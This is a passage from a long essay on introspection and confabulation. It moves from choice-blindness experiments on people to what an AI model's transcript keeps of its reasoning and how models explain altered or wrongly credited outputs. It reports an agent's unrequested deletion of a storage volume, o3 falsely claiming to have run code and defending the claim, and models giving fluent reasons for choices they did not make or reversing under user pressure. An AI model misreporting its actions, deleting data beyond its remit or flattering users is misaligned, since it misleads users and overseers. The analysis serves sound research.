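Sandis in effect treats every shopper as Bortolotti's Sylvia, who was wrong about the stockings but right about her reason, while Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation fits Roberto, who confabulated. The stocking data don't show which interpretation is correct. Sandis is right that the researchers moved freely between asking for people's reasons and asking what had influenced them, and a shopper asked why she chose a pair may sensibly give her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument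 that researchers have mistaken the causes of a decision process for the process itself, and have confused introspection with reasoning and retrospection.

The objection doesn't cover every study. The viewers who heard the power saw were asked a causal question, whether the noise had affected their ratings, and most answered incorrectly. A student who says "Tide" when prompted for a detergent has not chosen the word for a reason in Sandis's sense, so it is hard to interpret "my mother uses Tide" as a true report of one. Sandis also writes that no empirical evidence shows people to be systematically deceived about their agential reasons, but a lack of such evidence is weaker than evidence that people know their reasons. If a shopper settled on the last pair and only thought of its smoothness when the interviewer asked, smoothness played no part in the choice.

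### One hundred choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed a task that measures how each person chooses and lets an outsider see the same choices. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants, recruited online in the United States to be nationally representative in age, race and gender. In the first three studies, each person made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table with nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

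The standard model of such choices gives each attribute a weight *w* and each option a score *x* on that attribute. The value of an option is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and the person picks the option with the higher value. Suppose someone cares only about size, with a weight of 0.75, and the kitchen, with a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.6 and 0.2. Home A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.575 and home B is worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.49, so she takes A. Someone who looks only at size takes B. After 100 choices, a computer can estimate which weights and which method best fit a person's decisions.

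Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person may consider a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Combinations of these, together with the full weighted sum, gave six possible methods. Only 40 percent of participants used the full sum. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption probably led those researchers to misjudge how much people know about their choices.

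Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and which shortcuts they had used. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score by naming it. Excluding all single-attribute participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent got it entirely right, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance.

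These results surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 of them, the average prediction for the weights was a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. The experts' predictions about methods were more accurate: they expected 36 percent of participants to be entirely right.

In the last two studies, new participants acted as observers. Each saw all the choices of one earlier participant, the decider, and tried to report that person's weights and method. The researchers paid only the observers for accuracy, but the deciders still did better. The deciders' average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The deciders' advantage in naming their method was smaller, and on one measure in the film study it was not statistically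 reliable.

An observer test compares a person's account of her own behavior with that of an outsider who has seen the same record of it. If she is more accurate, she is using something the outsider lacks. If they are equally accurate, her account may come from the record, though the test can't rule out that she knew the answer in another way. Nisbett and Bellows ran a looser version, in which observers saw neither the file the subjects read nor the subjects' judgments. Researchers have also applied observer tests to language models.

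The deciders' greater accuracy doesn't show where their extra knowledge comes from. Morris and colleagues think it plausibly comes from introspection, but a decider might also remember similar choices or have a theory about herself, such as that she would hate a small home. Two findings count against memory and self-theories as the whole explanation. Deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their decider did no better. The researchers still consider the question open. They propose altering people's choices with subtle visual cues, whose effects would be hard to guess, and checking whether people can report the change.

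The deciders did better than the observers, which contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that observers would in general do as well. The result less clearly refutes their claim about processes, because they allowed that a person may know her own intentions and what she was attending to. If a decider resolved to go by location alone, they could count that resolution as content she can report, whereas Morris and colleagues count it as part of the choice process. Smith and Miller's complaint that Nisbett and Wilson never defined "process" still matters here.

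### Which choices people explain well

People could explain their choice of home much more easily than their choice of stockings. Every attribute in the table was visible, and each was a sensible reason to prefer one home to another. The stockings were identical, and few people would consider position a reason for choosing one. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves predicted that people would be accurate when the real influences were noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible causes. As support, they cited studies in which clinical psychologists' and stockbrokers' reports of how they weigh evidence at least partly matched their actual judgments. They attributed this to training in explicit rules about what should count.

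People explain their choices badly when the influence is something they would not think of as a reason, such as position, order or contrast with the previous item. They also tend to overlook the influence of things that did not happen. A man may sense that a colleague dislikes him because she has never been friendly, and then look for something hostile she said. People also find it hard to believe that small causes have large effects. The insomniacs whom Nisbett interviewed for an earlier study blamed stress or chronic anxiety rather than overheated rooms and irregular hours. Choices about other people may be even harder to explain because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people may not want to know or admit their social biases. Most real decisions also come without a table of each option's attributes, and Morris and colleagues think people may have less access to influences that are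 less explicit.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, even in the favorable conditions of the home and film studies. Morris and colleagues tested many possible predictors of accuracy, including a questionnaire on how much insight people think they have into themselves, but none worked. So a person's confidence in her self-knowledge is a poor guide to whether her explanation is right.

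Nisbett and Wilson expected delay to reduce the accuracy of people's explanations more than any other factor. People forget what was present when they made a choice, and they may fill the gap with whatever usually leads to such a choice, so their explanations should become more stereotyped over time. Participants in the home and film studies explained their choices in the same session, but the woman with the diary is explaining a resignation from twelve years ago. Disappointment over a colleague's promotion is a motive almost anyone would have suggested.

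## Choice blindness: people defending choices they did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position had swayed their shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper had explained her choice wrongly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They let people choose between photos of two faces, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

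### The card trick

The experimenter showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. For six of the pairs, the participant picked it up and immediately explained why they had chosen that face. In three of these six cases, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so about two seconds after the photographs were laid down, the participant was holding the face they had rejected.

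Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, others had five, and others could take as long as they liked. The pairs came in two sets, and independent raters scored the similarity within pairs at an average of 5.7 out of 10 for one set and 3.4 for the other.

Two people saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 percent) at the time. The researchers counted any sign of noticing, such as a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. People with unlimited time did better, but even with the less similar faces they noticed no more than 27 percent. Across all conditions, people missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones.

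Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd, first in general terms and then more directly. They then explained the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped pictures. The researchers counted these late identifications even if the person also picked out unswapped pictures. The total detection rate was still at most 26 percent. Participants who had noticed nothing also heard a description of an experiment with secret swaps, and 84 percent of them said they would have noticed.

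In an earlier version on a computer, an eye tracker showed that the 18 participants looked at the faces both while choosing and while explaining. They detected 37 percent of the swaps, counting those they reported only later. This makes it less likely that people miss swaps simply because they hardly look at the faces.

### Reasons for the wrong face

Raters who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in detail, feeling or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices, although the researchers had expected the swapped ones to score lower on all three. These scores were near the middle of a five-point scale, so boredom alone does not explain the match. Explanations of real choices averaged 33 characters and explanations of swapped choices 38. Participants were no more likely to laugh, have nothing to say or use the past tense when explaining a swapped face.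 One difference was that people questioned their own motives more often when explaining a swapped choice, though they did so in only 5 percent of those explanations.

Most reasons for liking a face, such as nice eyes, would suit many faces, but some can apply to only one of the pair. If a participant picked a blond woman, was handed a photo of a dark-haired one and gave the dark hair as the reason, that cannot have been why the participant chose the first photo. If a participant was handed a photo of a solemn woman and gave her smile as the reason, the participant was describing the face originally picked. The researchers found explanations of both types, so the swapped photo did not always replace the memory of the original choice.

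Johansson et al. looked for subtler differences in 391 new explanations from 80 people, 228 of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted hedges, pauses, nouns and words that other researchers have linked to lying. Liars tend to use fewer first-person pronouns, for example, but these participants used "I" and "me" about equally often in both cases. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and with more than fifty comparisons, chance alone would probably produce two or three differences of this size.

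### Jam, opinions and eyewitnesses

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, suggested that people may process faces as wholes and find it hard to put the differences between them into words. The study tested choice blindness with taste and smell. At a supermarket stall, shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, and shoppers sampled what they thought was their favorite again and explained their choice. According to an early account of the results, which accompanies Johansson et al., shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the pairs were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas smelling of mango and of liquorice, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the switches at the time and fewer than half counting later reports.

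In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a conjuring trick to reverse people's answers on a survey about moral questions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between 33 and 50 percent of the reversals at the time and defended reversed positions on contested issues. Hall and colleagues later reversed answers about politics and reported that this shifted people's voting intentions.

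In 2014, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach tested eyewitnesses by showing them a face they had not picked as if it were their choice. This is perhaps the most worrying use of the method, because a witness who accepts the wrong face and explains how she recognized it would be giving evidence against someone she never identified.

False feedback can also change what people like. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer, then rate every face for attractiveness. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again about two weeks later. The table shows how much more these 25 liked the faces they had chosen than those they had rejected, measured in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

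| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a swapped choice roughly halved the preference for the original face that day, but two weeks later the three groups of faces no longer differed. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reported lasting changes in political attitudes, so the effect may sometimes persist. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspect that such shifts are ordinary changes of mind combined with a fading memory of the first choice.

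### Why detection rates vary

Detection rates vary partly because researchers count detections differently. In a study by Taya and colleagues, participants noticed 16.9 percent of swaps at the time, and 37.5 percent of participants noticed at least one. Another 37.5 percent mentioned the swaps when asked afterwards whether there had been any problems with the task. When then told that one of two groups had seen swapped faces, 81.3 percent of participants placed themselves in that group. The researchers treated the later figures as an upper limit because some people may have been guessing. They also described the 2005 result as detection by 26 percent of participants, when it was 26 percent of swaps.

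People also become suspicious after they catch one swap. In a computer experiment that Johansson and colleagues ran before the card trick, participants detected 32 percent of swaps, but only 20 percent when the researchers excluded all trials after each person's first detection. Studies with many swaps will therefore tend to report higher detection rates than studies with few.

People also detect more swaps when their preferences are strong. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85 percent of swaps. In another, people noticed nearly all the changes made to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People with strong political views detect more changes to their answers than people who don't care about the topic. A weak preference conflicts less with the false outcome, and the person may not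 mind that outcome much either.

People can't notice a swap if they have forgotten what they chose. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, especially in black and white, and detection falls when days pass between the choice and the false feedback, as in the eyewitness study. The low detection rates for faces may therefore reflect poor memory for faces as much as poor insight into one's own reasons.

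### Noticing without saying so

James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested in 2006 that participants might suspect a swap but be unwilling to tell the experimenter. Hall and his colleagues replied that they had tested close to 500 people and that many were utterly surprised to learn of the swaps. They also thought it odd that someone would secretly notice a swap and then claim that she would have noticed if one had happened.

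Grassi and colleagues tested the suggestion. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of color photographs and asked which photograph in each pair had scored higher in a photography competition. Participants had to explain 16 of their choices, eight of which the computer had swapped. Before each explanation, the picture appeared for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, revealed the swaps, and had them pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They repeated the experiment with 23 new participants and black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

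| | Color photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Correctly picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Neither | 7% | 26% |

In both experiments, participants' pupils were wider after a swap than after a real outcome, even when they said nothing about it. With the color photographs, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed them. Ten participants never reported a swap while explaining their choices, but they picked out 6.7 of the eight swaps on average. Nine of these ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Most people who reported some swaps but not others said they had at first assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Grassi and colleagues estimate that up to 80 percent of participants in this experiment kept quiet about swaps they had noticed.

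The evidence is strong for the photographs but weaker for the faces, which resemble the original study more closely. Participants later picked out 20 of the 68 face swaps (29 percent) that they had not reported at the time. They also picked out about 9 percent of the unswapped pairs, so some of the 20 were probably guesses. Grassi and colleagues combine the experiments and conclude that people had noticed 65.5 percent of unreported swaps, but most of those swaps come from the photographs. Their test also depends on memory, since someone who learns that there were swaps may recall which photograph she liked and which one she discussed, and only then realize that they were different.

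Wider pupils may not indicate that someone noticed a swap. Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier found the same response to unreported swaps, but they attributed it to mental effort and concluded that participants had not noticed. The 2005 participants also behaved differently from the 41 who saw photographs. When Johansson and colleagues asked them whether anything had seemed odd, their answers revealed only one swap that a participant had noticed but not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, though they see no reason why people would be worse at noticing errors there. They point out that someone who doubts a card trick has to question either her own memory or the experimenter's honesty, while a computer user can blame the keyboard.

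When a participant doesn't report the swap, her explanation may be confabulated or merely polite, depending on what she knew. Eight of the ten who never reported a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped picture. Grassi and colleagues say these people confabulated, but confabulators are sincere, and someone who knows she picked the other photograph is only playing along when she explains why she chose this one. She may also, like Bortolotti's Swati, have taken the question as a request to say what is good about the picture. Other participants seem to have changed their minds on seeing the picture, and may honestly have described what they now liked about it.

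Silent detection therefore accounts for some of these explanations, and probably most of them when the pictures are easy to remember. It does not account for a person who misses the swap and praises a feature that only the wrong picture has. Someone who noticed the swap but politely kept quiet could give the same explanation, word for word. In both experiments, predictions from the pupil data of who would report a swap were no better than chance.

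### Fifty annotators

Companies train chat models partly on people's judgments about which of two replies is better. Wu tested whether people making such judgments would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies and wrote justifications for ten of their choices. For four of these ten, the page showed only the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

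The workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. For the 182 unnoticed swaps, Wu compared the worker's justification with both replies. In 42 cases, the justification matched the reply on the page. For example, one worker had chosen a reply that mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". In 69 cases, the justification matched the reply the worker had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it").

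Wu interprets the 69 as signs of implicit detection, meaning that the workers remembered their choice without realizing the page contradicted it. Alternatively, they may have written from memory and barely read the page, which appeared less than a second after they chose. In either case, their justifications drew on a reply they had read and preferred. They may still have named the wrong reason for preferring it, but that reason did not come from the false page.

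The classification of the justifications is somewhat uncertain. Language models did the initial classification, and a second round of checks on the justifications that seemed to match the swapped reply moved 13 to other categories. Wu reports verifying the initial classifications by hand but says further human checks would strengthen the result.

The detection rate was low partly because the choices mattered little to the workers, who agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Also, nine workers objected to none of their four swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that whether workers noticed doesn't matter for training a model, because a swapped label is wrong either way. However, it matters a great deal for judging whether a worker's explanation was sincere.

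### Explaining from a false record

In all these experiments, the participant explains her choice with a false record of it in front of her. The card stands for the face she pointed to, the survey shows the answers she supposedly gave, and Wu's page explicitly identifies the reply as the one she selected. She also remembers choosing, but when her memory conflicts with the record, she often goes along with the record. In that case, her first mistake is about *what* she chose. Because she never made the choice she is explaining, any reason she gives for having made it must be new.

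It can be sensible to trust the record. The picture on a card does not normally change, and as Grassi and colleagues point out, it is rational to revise a belief on strong evidence. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting outcomes they wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached them through an incorrect movement. The participants seem to have given more weight to what their hand had done than to which face they had preferred.

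Johansson and colleagues consider whether people also confabulate explanations of their real choices, because these explanations look so much like those of swapped choices. The resemblance alone cannot show that they do, since a remembered reason and a lucky guess can sound the same. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Hall and colleagues call the method neutral on this question and treat confabulation about real choices as a hypothesis they still have to test. Even so, a fluent, detailed and confident explanation is poor evidence that the speaker remembers her reasons, because people gave equally good explanations of choices they had not made.

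With a true record, an observer usually can't tell whether a speaker is relying on memory or on the record, because the two agree. A participant holding the face she really chose may remember what attracted her, or she may look again and find something she likes. Looking again would often give the right answer, since the same person is judging the same face a few seconds later. Wu's swaps make memory and the record disagree. Of the 111 justifications that matched one specific reply and did not mention a swap, 69 drew on the reply the worker had chosen and 42 on the one shown. If workers explain their real choices in the same way, many of those explanations rest on memory and a substantial minority on rereading the page. But these workers had made the choice moments earlier. The woman with the diary has only the entry, and if someone had changed "Dana got the promotion" to "Dana got the corner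 office", she might have told her son that she quit because Dana got the office.

Explaining a choice can also strengthen a person's preference for what she chose, even when the record she works from is accurate. On the day of Taya and colleagues' experiment, participants favored the faces they had chosen more strongly if they had explained the choice than if they had only made it. Someone who explained a choice and was then asked how strongly she had felt when she made it might therefore overstate her preference.

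## What a transcript preserves of a model's decision

Many of Wu's annotators remembered which reply they had chosen and justified it even though the page showed them the other one. A language model has no such memory. Apart from its weights, it can consult only its context and the values it computes from that context to explain an earlier act. What it can base an explanation on therefore depends on how much of the session is still in its context when someone asks.

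### From a full session to a bare log

The most informative case is a question asked in the same session, while the agent's reasoning is still in the context. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply or run a command. The model can then consult that reasoning along with its instructions, the command and the result, so the PocketOS agent could have repeated any guess it had written down before the deletion. The context lacks only the influences on the command that the reasoning left out or misstated, and how often that happens is a separate question.

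If someone loads the complete transcript, reasoning included, into a new session with the same model, the model recovers almost all of its earlier state, unlike a person reading about their own past. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the sequence of tokens a model has processed fixes its computational state. The values it computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so rereading the old text reproduces the old values, apart from small rounding differences. The user's question adds new values at the end without changing the earlier ones. Even so, the model may be unable to describe what those values did.

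The text also has to match token for token. It includes the toolmaker's instructions, the result of every command and the markers between turns. A user who copies the visible conversation into a new window leaves most of these out.

When the software has removed the reasoning from the transcript, the same model reads a text in which the agent went straight from an error message to a deletion. The model computes its activations from that shorter text, so they differ from the ones it had when it acted. It no longer has the considerations the agent wrote down or the options the agent rejected. It may arrive at the same considerations again, but so might an outsider reading the log.

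Long sessions outgrow the context window, so coding tools often replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic recommends that developers who do this themselves use the simplest method, which is to put a summary of the session into one message and add the user's next instruction. No earlier reasoning remains, and the model starts reasoning again from the summary. If the summary reads "Deleted an unused staging volume to clear a credential error", a later reader can't tell whether the summarizer copied the motive from the reasoning or inferred it. Developers can reduce this problem by telling the summarizer what to keep, and one of Anthropic's sample instructions is to preserve every "stated assumption". A note in a memory file has the same weakness and is often shorter.

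A bare list of tool calls includes the commands, perhaps with times and results, but not the user's request, the project's rules or the files the agent had read. Anyone explaining a deletion from such a list, including the model that carried it out, has to rely on general ideas about why programmers delete things. Nisbett and Bellows's observers were in the same position when they rated what would influence a judgment without seeing the applicant's file.

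A different model may have a much fuller transcript and still be in a poor position to explain the decision, because its weights compute different values from the same words. It may also lack the original model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers, explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning and that only certain models can read each other's. On Anthropic's own service, moving a conversation from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 keeps the earlier reasoning, but moving it in the opposite direction drops it. A Grok model that resumes a Claude Code session can't read Claude's encrypted reasoning, so it has the actions without the thinking that preceded them.

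### Whether vendors keep the reasoning

Vendors generally keep a model's reasoning in the context while it works through a series of commands, because the model needs it to continue. For some models, they remove the reasoning when the user sends the next message, so a model asked "why did you do that?" no longer has the best evidence for the answer in its context.

What a transcript preserves differs between companies and between models from the same company. Anthropic's page describes its models as of November 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* covers GPT-5.5, which was current in June 2026, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes the encrypted reasoning that Gemini models return.

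| Model | Earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Stays in the context by default |
| Older Claude models | Anthropic's software removes it |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's software discards it |
| gpt-oss | Developers should drop it once the model has given a final answer |
| Gemini 3 | Developers should send it back, but Google checks this only within the current turn |

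The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which keeps its earlier reasoning but produces such reasoning only if the toolmaker turns the feature on. The confession could therefore draw on that reasoning only if Cursor had turned the feature on and had sent the reasoning back with Crane's question.

Editing a session can also remove reasoning. If an investigator deletes a customer's name from an early message and then asks a recent Claude model to explain a later action, Anthropic's software may reject the request or, if the developer has chosen that option, drop all the reasoning after the edit. Anthropic introduced this check to stop people from replaying reasoning under instructions other than those that produced it.

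Even when the model still has its reasoning, the user usually can't see it. No setting on Anthropic's service returns the raw text. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent Claude models they have to request it. Some of these models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in a reply. OpenAI likewise shows only summaries for GPT-5.5. This complicates any observer test on a commercial agent, because an agent that explains its actions better than an outsider who has read the log may just have had more text to read. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give the outsider the hidden reasoning too.

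Some recent Claude models write progress updates for the person watching before they run a command, and these are easier to use. In Anthropic's example, the agent writes that it has confirmed that some code never refreshes an expired token and that it is editing a file to add the refresh. The reason therefore appears in the log before the action. The model can skip these updates, and users see only summaries of them, and only if the toolmaker displays them.

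Missing reasoning was also one proposed explanation for a well-known case of a model making false claims about its own actions. In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code when it had no tool to do so, and defended these claims at length when users challenged it. Transluce suggested that o3 may no longer have had its earlier reasoning when the user asked about it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* confirms that o3's reasoning tokens disappear after each turn. So when a user asked o3 how it had got a number, its context contained the number and its claim to have run a program, but no record of how it had produced either.

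The hypothesis better explains why o3 defended its false claims than why it made them in the first place. When o3 first claimed to have run code, the reasoning behind that reply was still in its context, so something else must have led to the claim. Outsiders could not easily test the hypothesis, because OpenAI showed them only summaries of o3's reasoning.

### A choice with no reason behind it

Even a complete transcript may not contain the reason for a choice, because there may not have been one. Suppose an agent must name one of three ways to deal with a failing test: (A) fix the code, (B) rewrite the test or (C) skip it. The model gives A a probability of 40 percent, B 35 percent and C 25 percent. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 100, picking A if it is below 40, B if it is from 40 to 75, and C if it is above 75. The number is 52, so the log shows B.

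Something in the model gave B its 35 percent, perhaps the fact that the test looked out of date, and the agent might be able to report it. But on balance the model's computation favored A, and B was chosen because of a random draw in software outside the model. If the random number had been 31, the log would show A, although the model's state just before the draw would have been the same. Over a thousand sessions, the log would show B about 350 times and C about 250 times, so in about 600 sessions the agent would have taken an option the model had not ranked highest.

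Someone who asks "why did you choose B?" usually means "rather than A", and the accurate answer is that A was slightly more likely but B was sampled. An agent that finds only B in its transcript is more likely to argue for B. Its argument may be a good justification, but it can't give the motivating reason for choosing B over A, because there was none. "Why B rather than C?" is a different question, because the model did favor B over C, even though C could have been sampled.

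Developers could once avoid the draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. Anthropic's recent models don't accept that setting. By default, they sample from the most likely tokens that together make up 99 percent of the probability, so all three options in the example would still be possible.

Shkolnikov measured how often sampling returns an answer the model ranked lower. He gave two models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. He recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling any answers. The normal sampling rules excluded the false answer in all but 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. In the remaining cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of these false answers had a lower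 probability than the true one. Shkolnikov calls treating such an answer as the model's preference "selection misattribution". These questions had correct answers that the models could look up, and the problem should be greater for choices like the one between A, B and C, where no option is clearly best.

Models that reason before answering are a harder case, because the random draw may come earlier. Suppose the reasoning could begin with "The quickest fix" or "The safest fix", and the software happens to pick "quickest". By the time the model names an option, the reasoning may have raised the probability of B to 97 percent. If the reasoning guided the choice, speed is a motivating reason for B, even though it came up first by chance. People don't choose which consideration occurs to them first either, and we still count it as their reason. In this case, the transcript contains the reason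 only if the reasoning is kept. Otherwise, it again shows only B.

### The secret number

A user asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 10, keep it secret and reply only "DONE", which it does. Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". It seems natural to conclude that the model had been thinking of 7 all along.

Suppose the user plays the game a hundred times with the same questions and the same replies up to the last one. Since the text is identical each time, the model's state is identical too. If it then answers 7 in some games and 3 in others, the difference must have arisen when the software sampled the last reply, not from a number already chosen. Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the mistake of treating a choice or reason first stated in a later report as if it had existed earlier. The mistake is possible even without random sampling.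 A model that answers 7 every time shows what it favors after reading the question, which may differ from anything in its state when it wrote "DONE".

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar point in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and answers each question about it. A language model can answer every question without having settled on an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. An agent that explains its motives from a log can likewise choose a motive because it fits every line of the log.

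Shkolnikov tested a version of the secret number game on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When he later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread over the ten options. When he added a sentence to the instructions saying that its secret choice was option 8, the model gave option 8 about 99.9 percent of the probability. When he instead asked for the two-digit number listed beside the option, both models gave the right number in all 160 cases.

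He also let the software sample a choice and wrote it into the conversation. The models' later answers matched it about 99 percent of the time. When he asked why the model had chosen that option, it gave an explanation for whichever option the software had sampled. When the instructions included a reason for the choice, that 8 is an even number, the model repeated that reason.

In an earlier study, Luo and colleagues asked models for their secret choice at several points in a game and found that the answer drifted, which they interpreted as a change in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the models' context contained no choice, and almost none when it did. The drifting answers may therefore reflect only what each new question led the model to favor.

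This is a preprint by one author, and neither model is among the leading commercial ones. The finding that identical transcripts produce identical states follows from how such models work, so it doesn't depend on which ones he used. The results on recovering choices are empirical and may not carry over exactly to other models, though they are unsurprising, since models are good at repeating what is in their context.

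The result on explanations is weaker than it sounds. Shkolnikov asked for them with a single question that told the model to begin "I chose index N because", then scored each answer by extracting the number. An honest agent with a real reason would also explain the option it had chosen. The more important finding is that the models gave reasons at all for a choice that came from a random draw, much as Johansson and colleagues' participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

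The argument does not show that models have no unspoken reasons. It rules out hidden differences only between runs with the same transcript, and Shkolnikov does not deny that models may contain representations resembling a belief or a secretly chosen option. Before the PocketOS deletion, the agent's context was full of details about staging, and the model may have computed something equivalent to "this volume is only for staging" without writing it down. Asking it again would not settle whether it did. Even if a hundred replies all mentioned a guess about staging, the model could have made that guess before the deletion, or staging could just be the obvious explanation for anyone who reads the transcript. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the model's internal values just before the command, or change them and see whether it still deletes the volume.

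A model that reasons before replying can play the secret number game fairly. It can write "7" in its reasoning and then reply "DONE", which puts it in a different state than if it had written "3". When the user asks for the number, Claude Opus 5.5 would normally still have the "7" in its context. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's software would have discarded the "7" by then, so the model might answer "3" even though it had chosen 7.

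## How models explain outputs that were altered or wrongly credited to them

In the secret number game, the transcript may contain no choice for the model to report. Researchers have also tested how models respond to false information about what they wrote. Some studies misstated which option a model had picked, some changed its earlier text, and one altered its internal activations as well. These tests resemble the choice blindness experiments, in which people were handed the photograph they had rejected.

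### Telling a model that it preferred the other reply

After the experiment with human annotators, Wu tested fifteen models from eight companies on 200 pairs of chatbot replies. Each model picked the better reply in each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu credited the model with the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that reply stronger. The model's real choice and its reasons stayed in the context. A control version used the same wording with the correct letter.

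Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected in 99 of 100 trials, but Wu prints a case in which it did not. It had chosen Response B for trying to steer the conversation toward practical steps, and had called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user said it had chosen A, it wrote that A "directly addresses the user's request for specific information" and that B introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent".

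Wu calls the new justification confabulated, but the model was asked what makes A stronger, which is a request for a justifying reason, and it did not claim that these points had influenced it earlier. It also began its reply with "Choice: A", as if it were choosing again. Still, the model could argue equally fluently for either reply, so its arguments are poor evidence of what led to its choice.

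In another condition, the user stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent across thirteen models, with the other two excluded because of a coding error. Many of the thirteen had reliably corrected the calm misstatement, so Wu infers that they could identify their earlier choice and abandoned it anyway. Deference could also explain some of the cases in which models accepted the calm misstatement, since a model that goes along with a mistaken user may write the same reply as one that has lost track of its choice.

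Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak. However, Wu counts a preference as weak when the model picked the reply that human annotators rejected, which does not directly measure how strongly the model favored that reply.

### When only the letter remains

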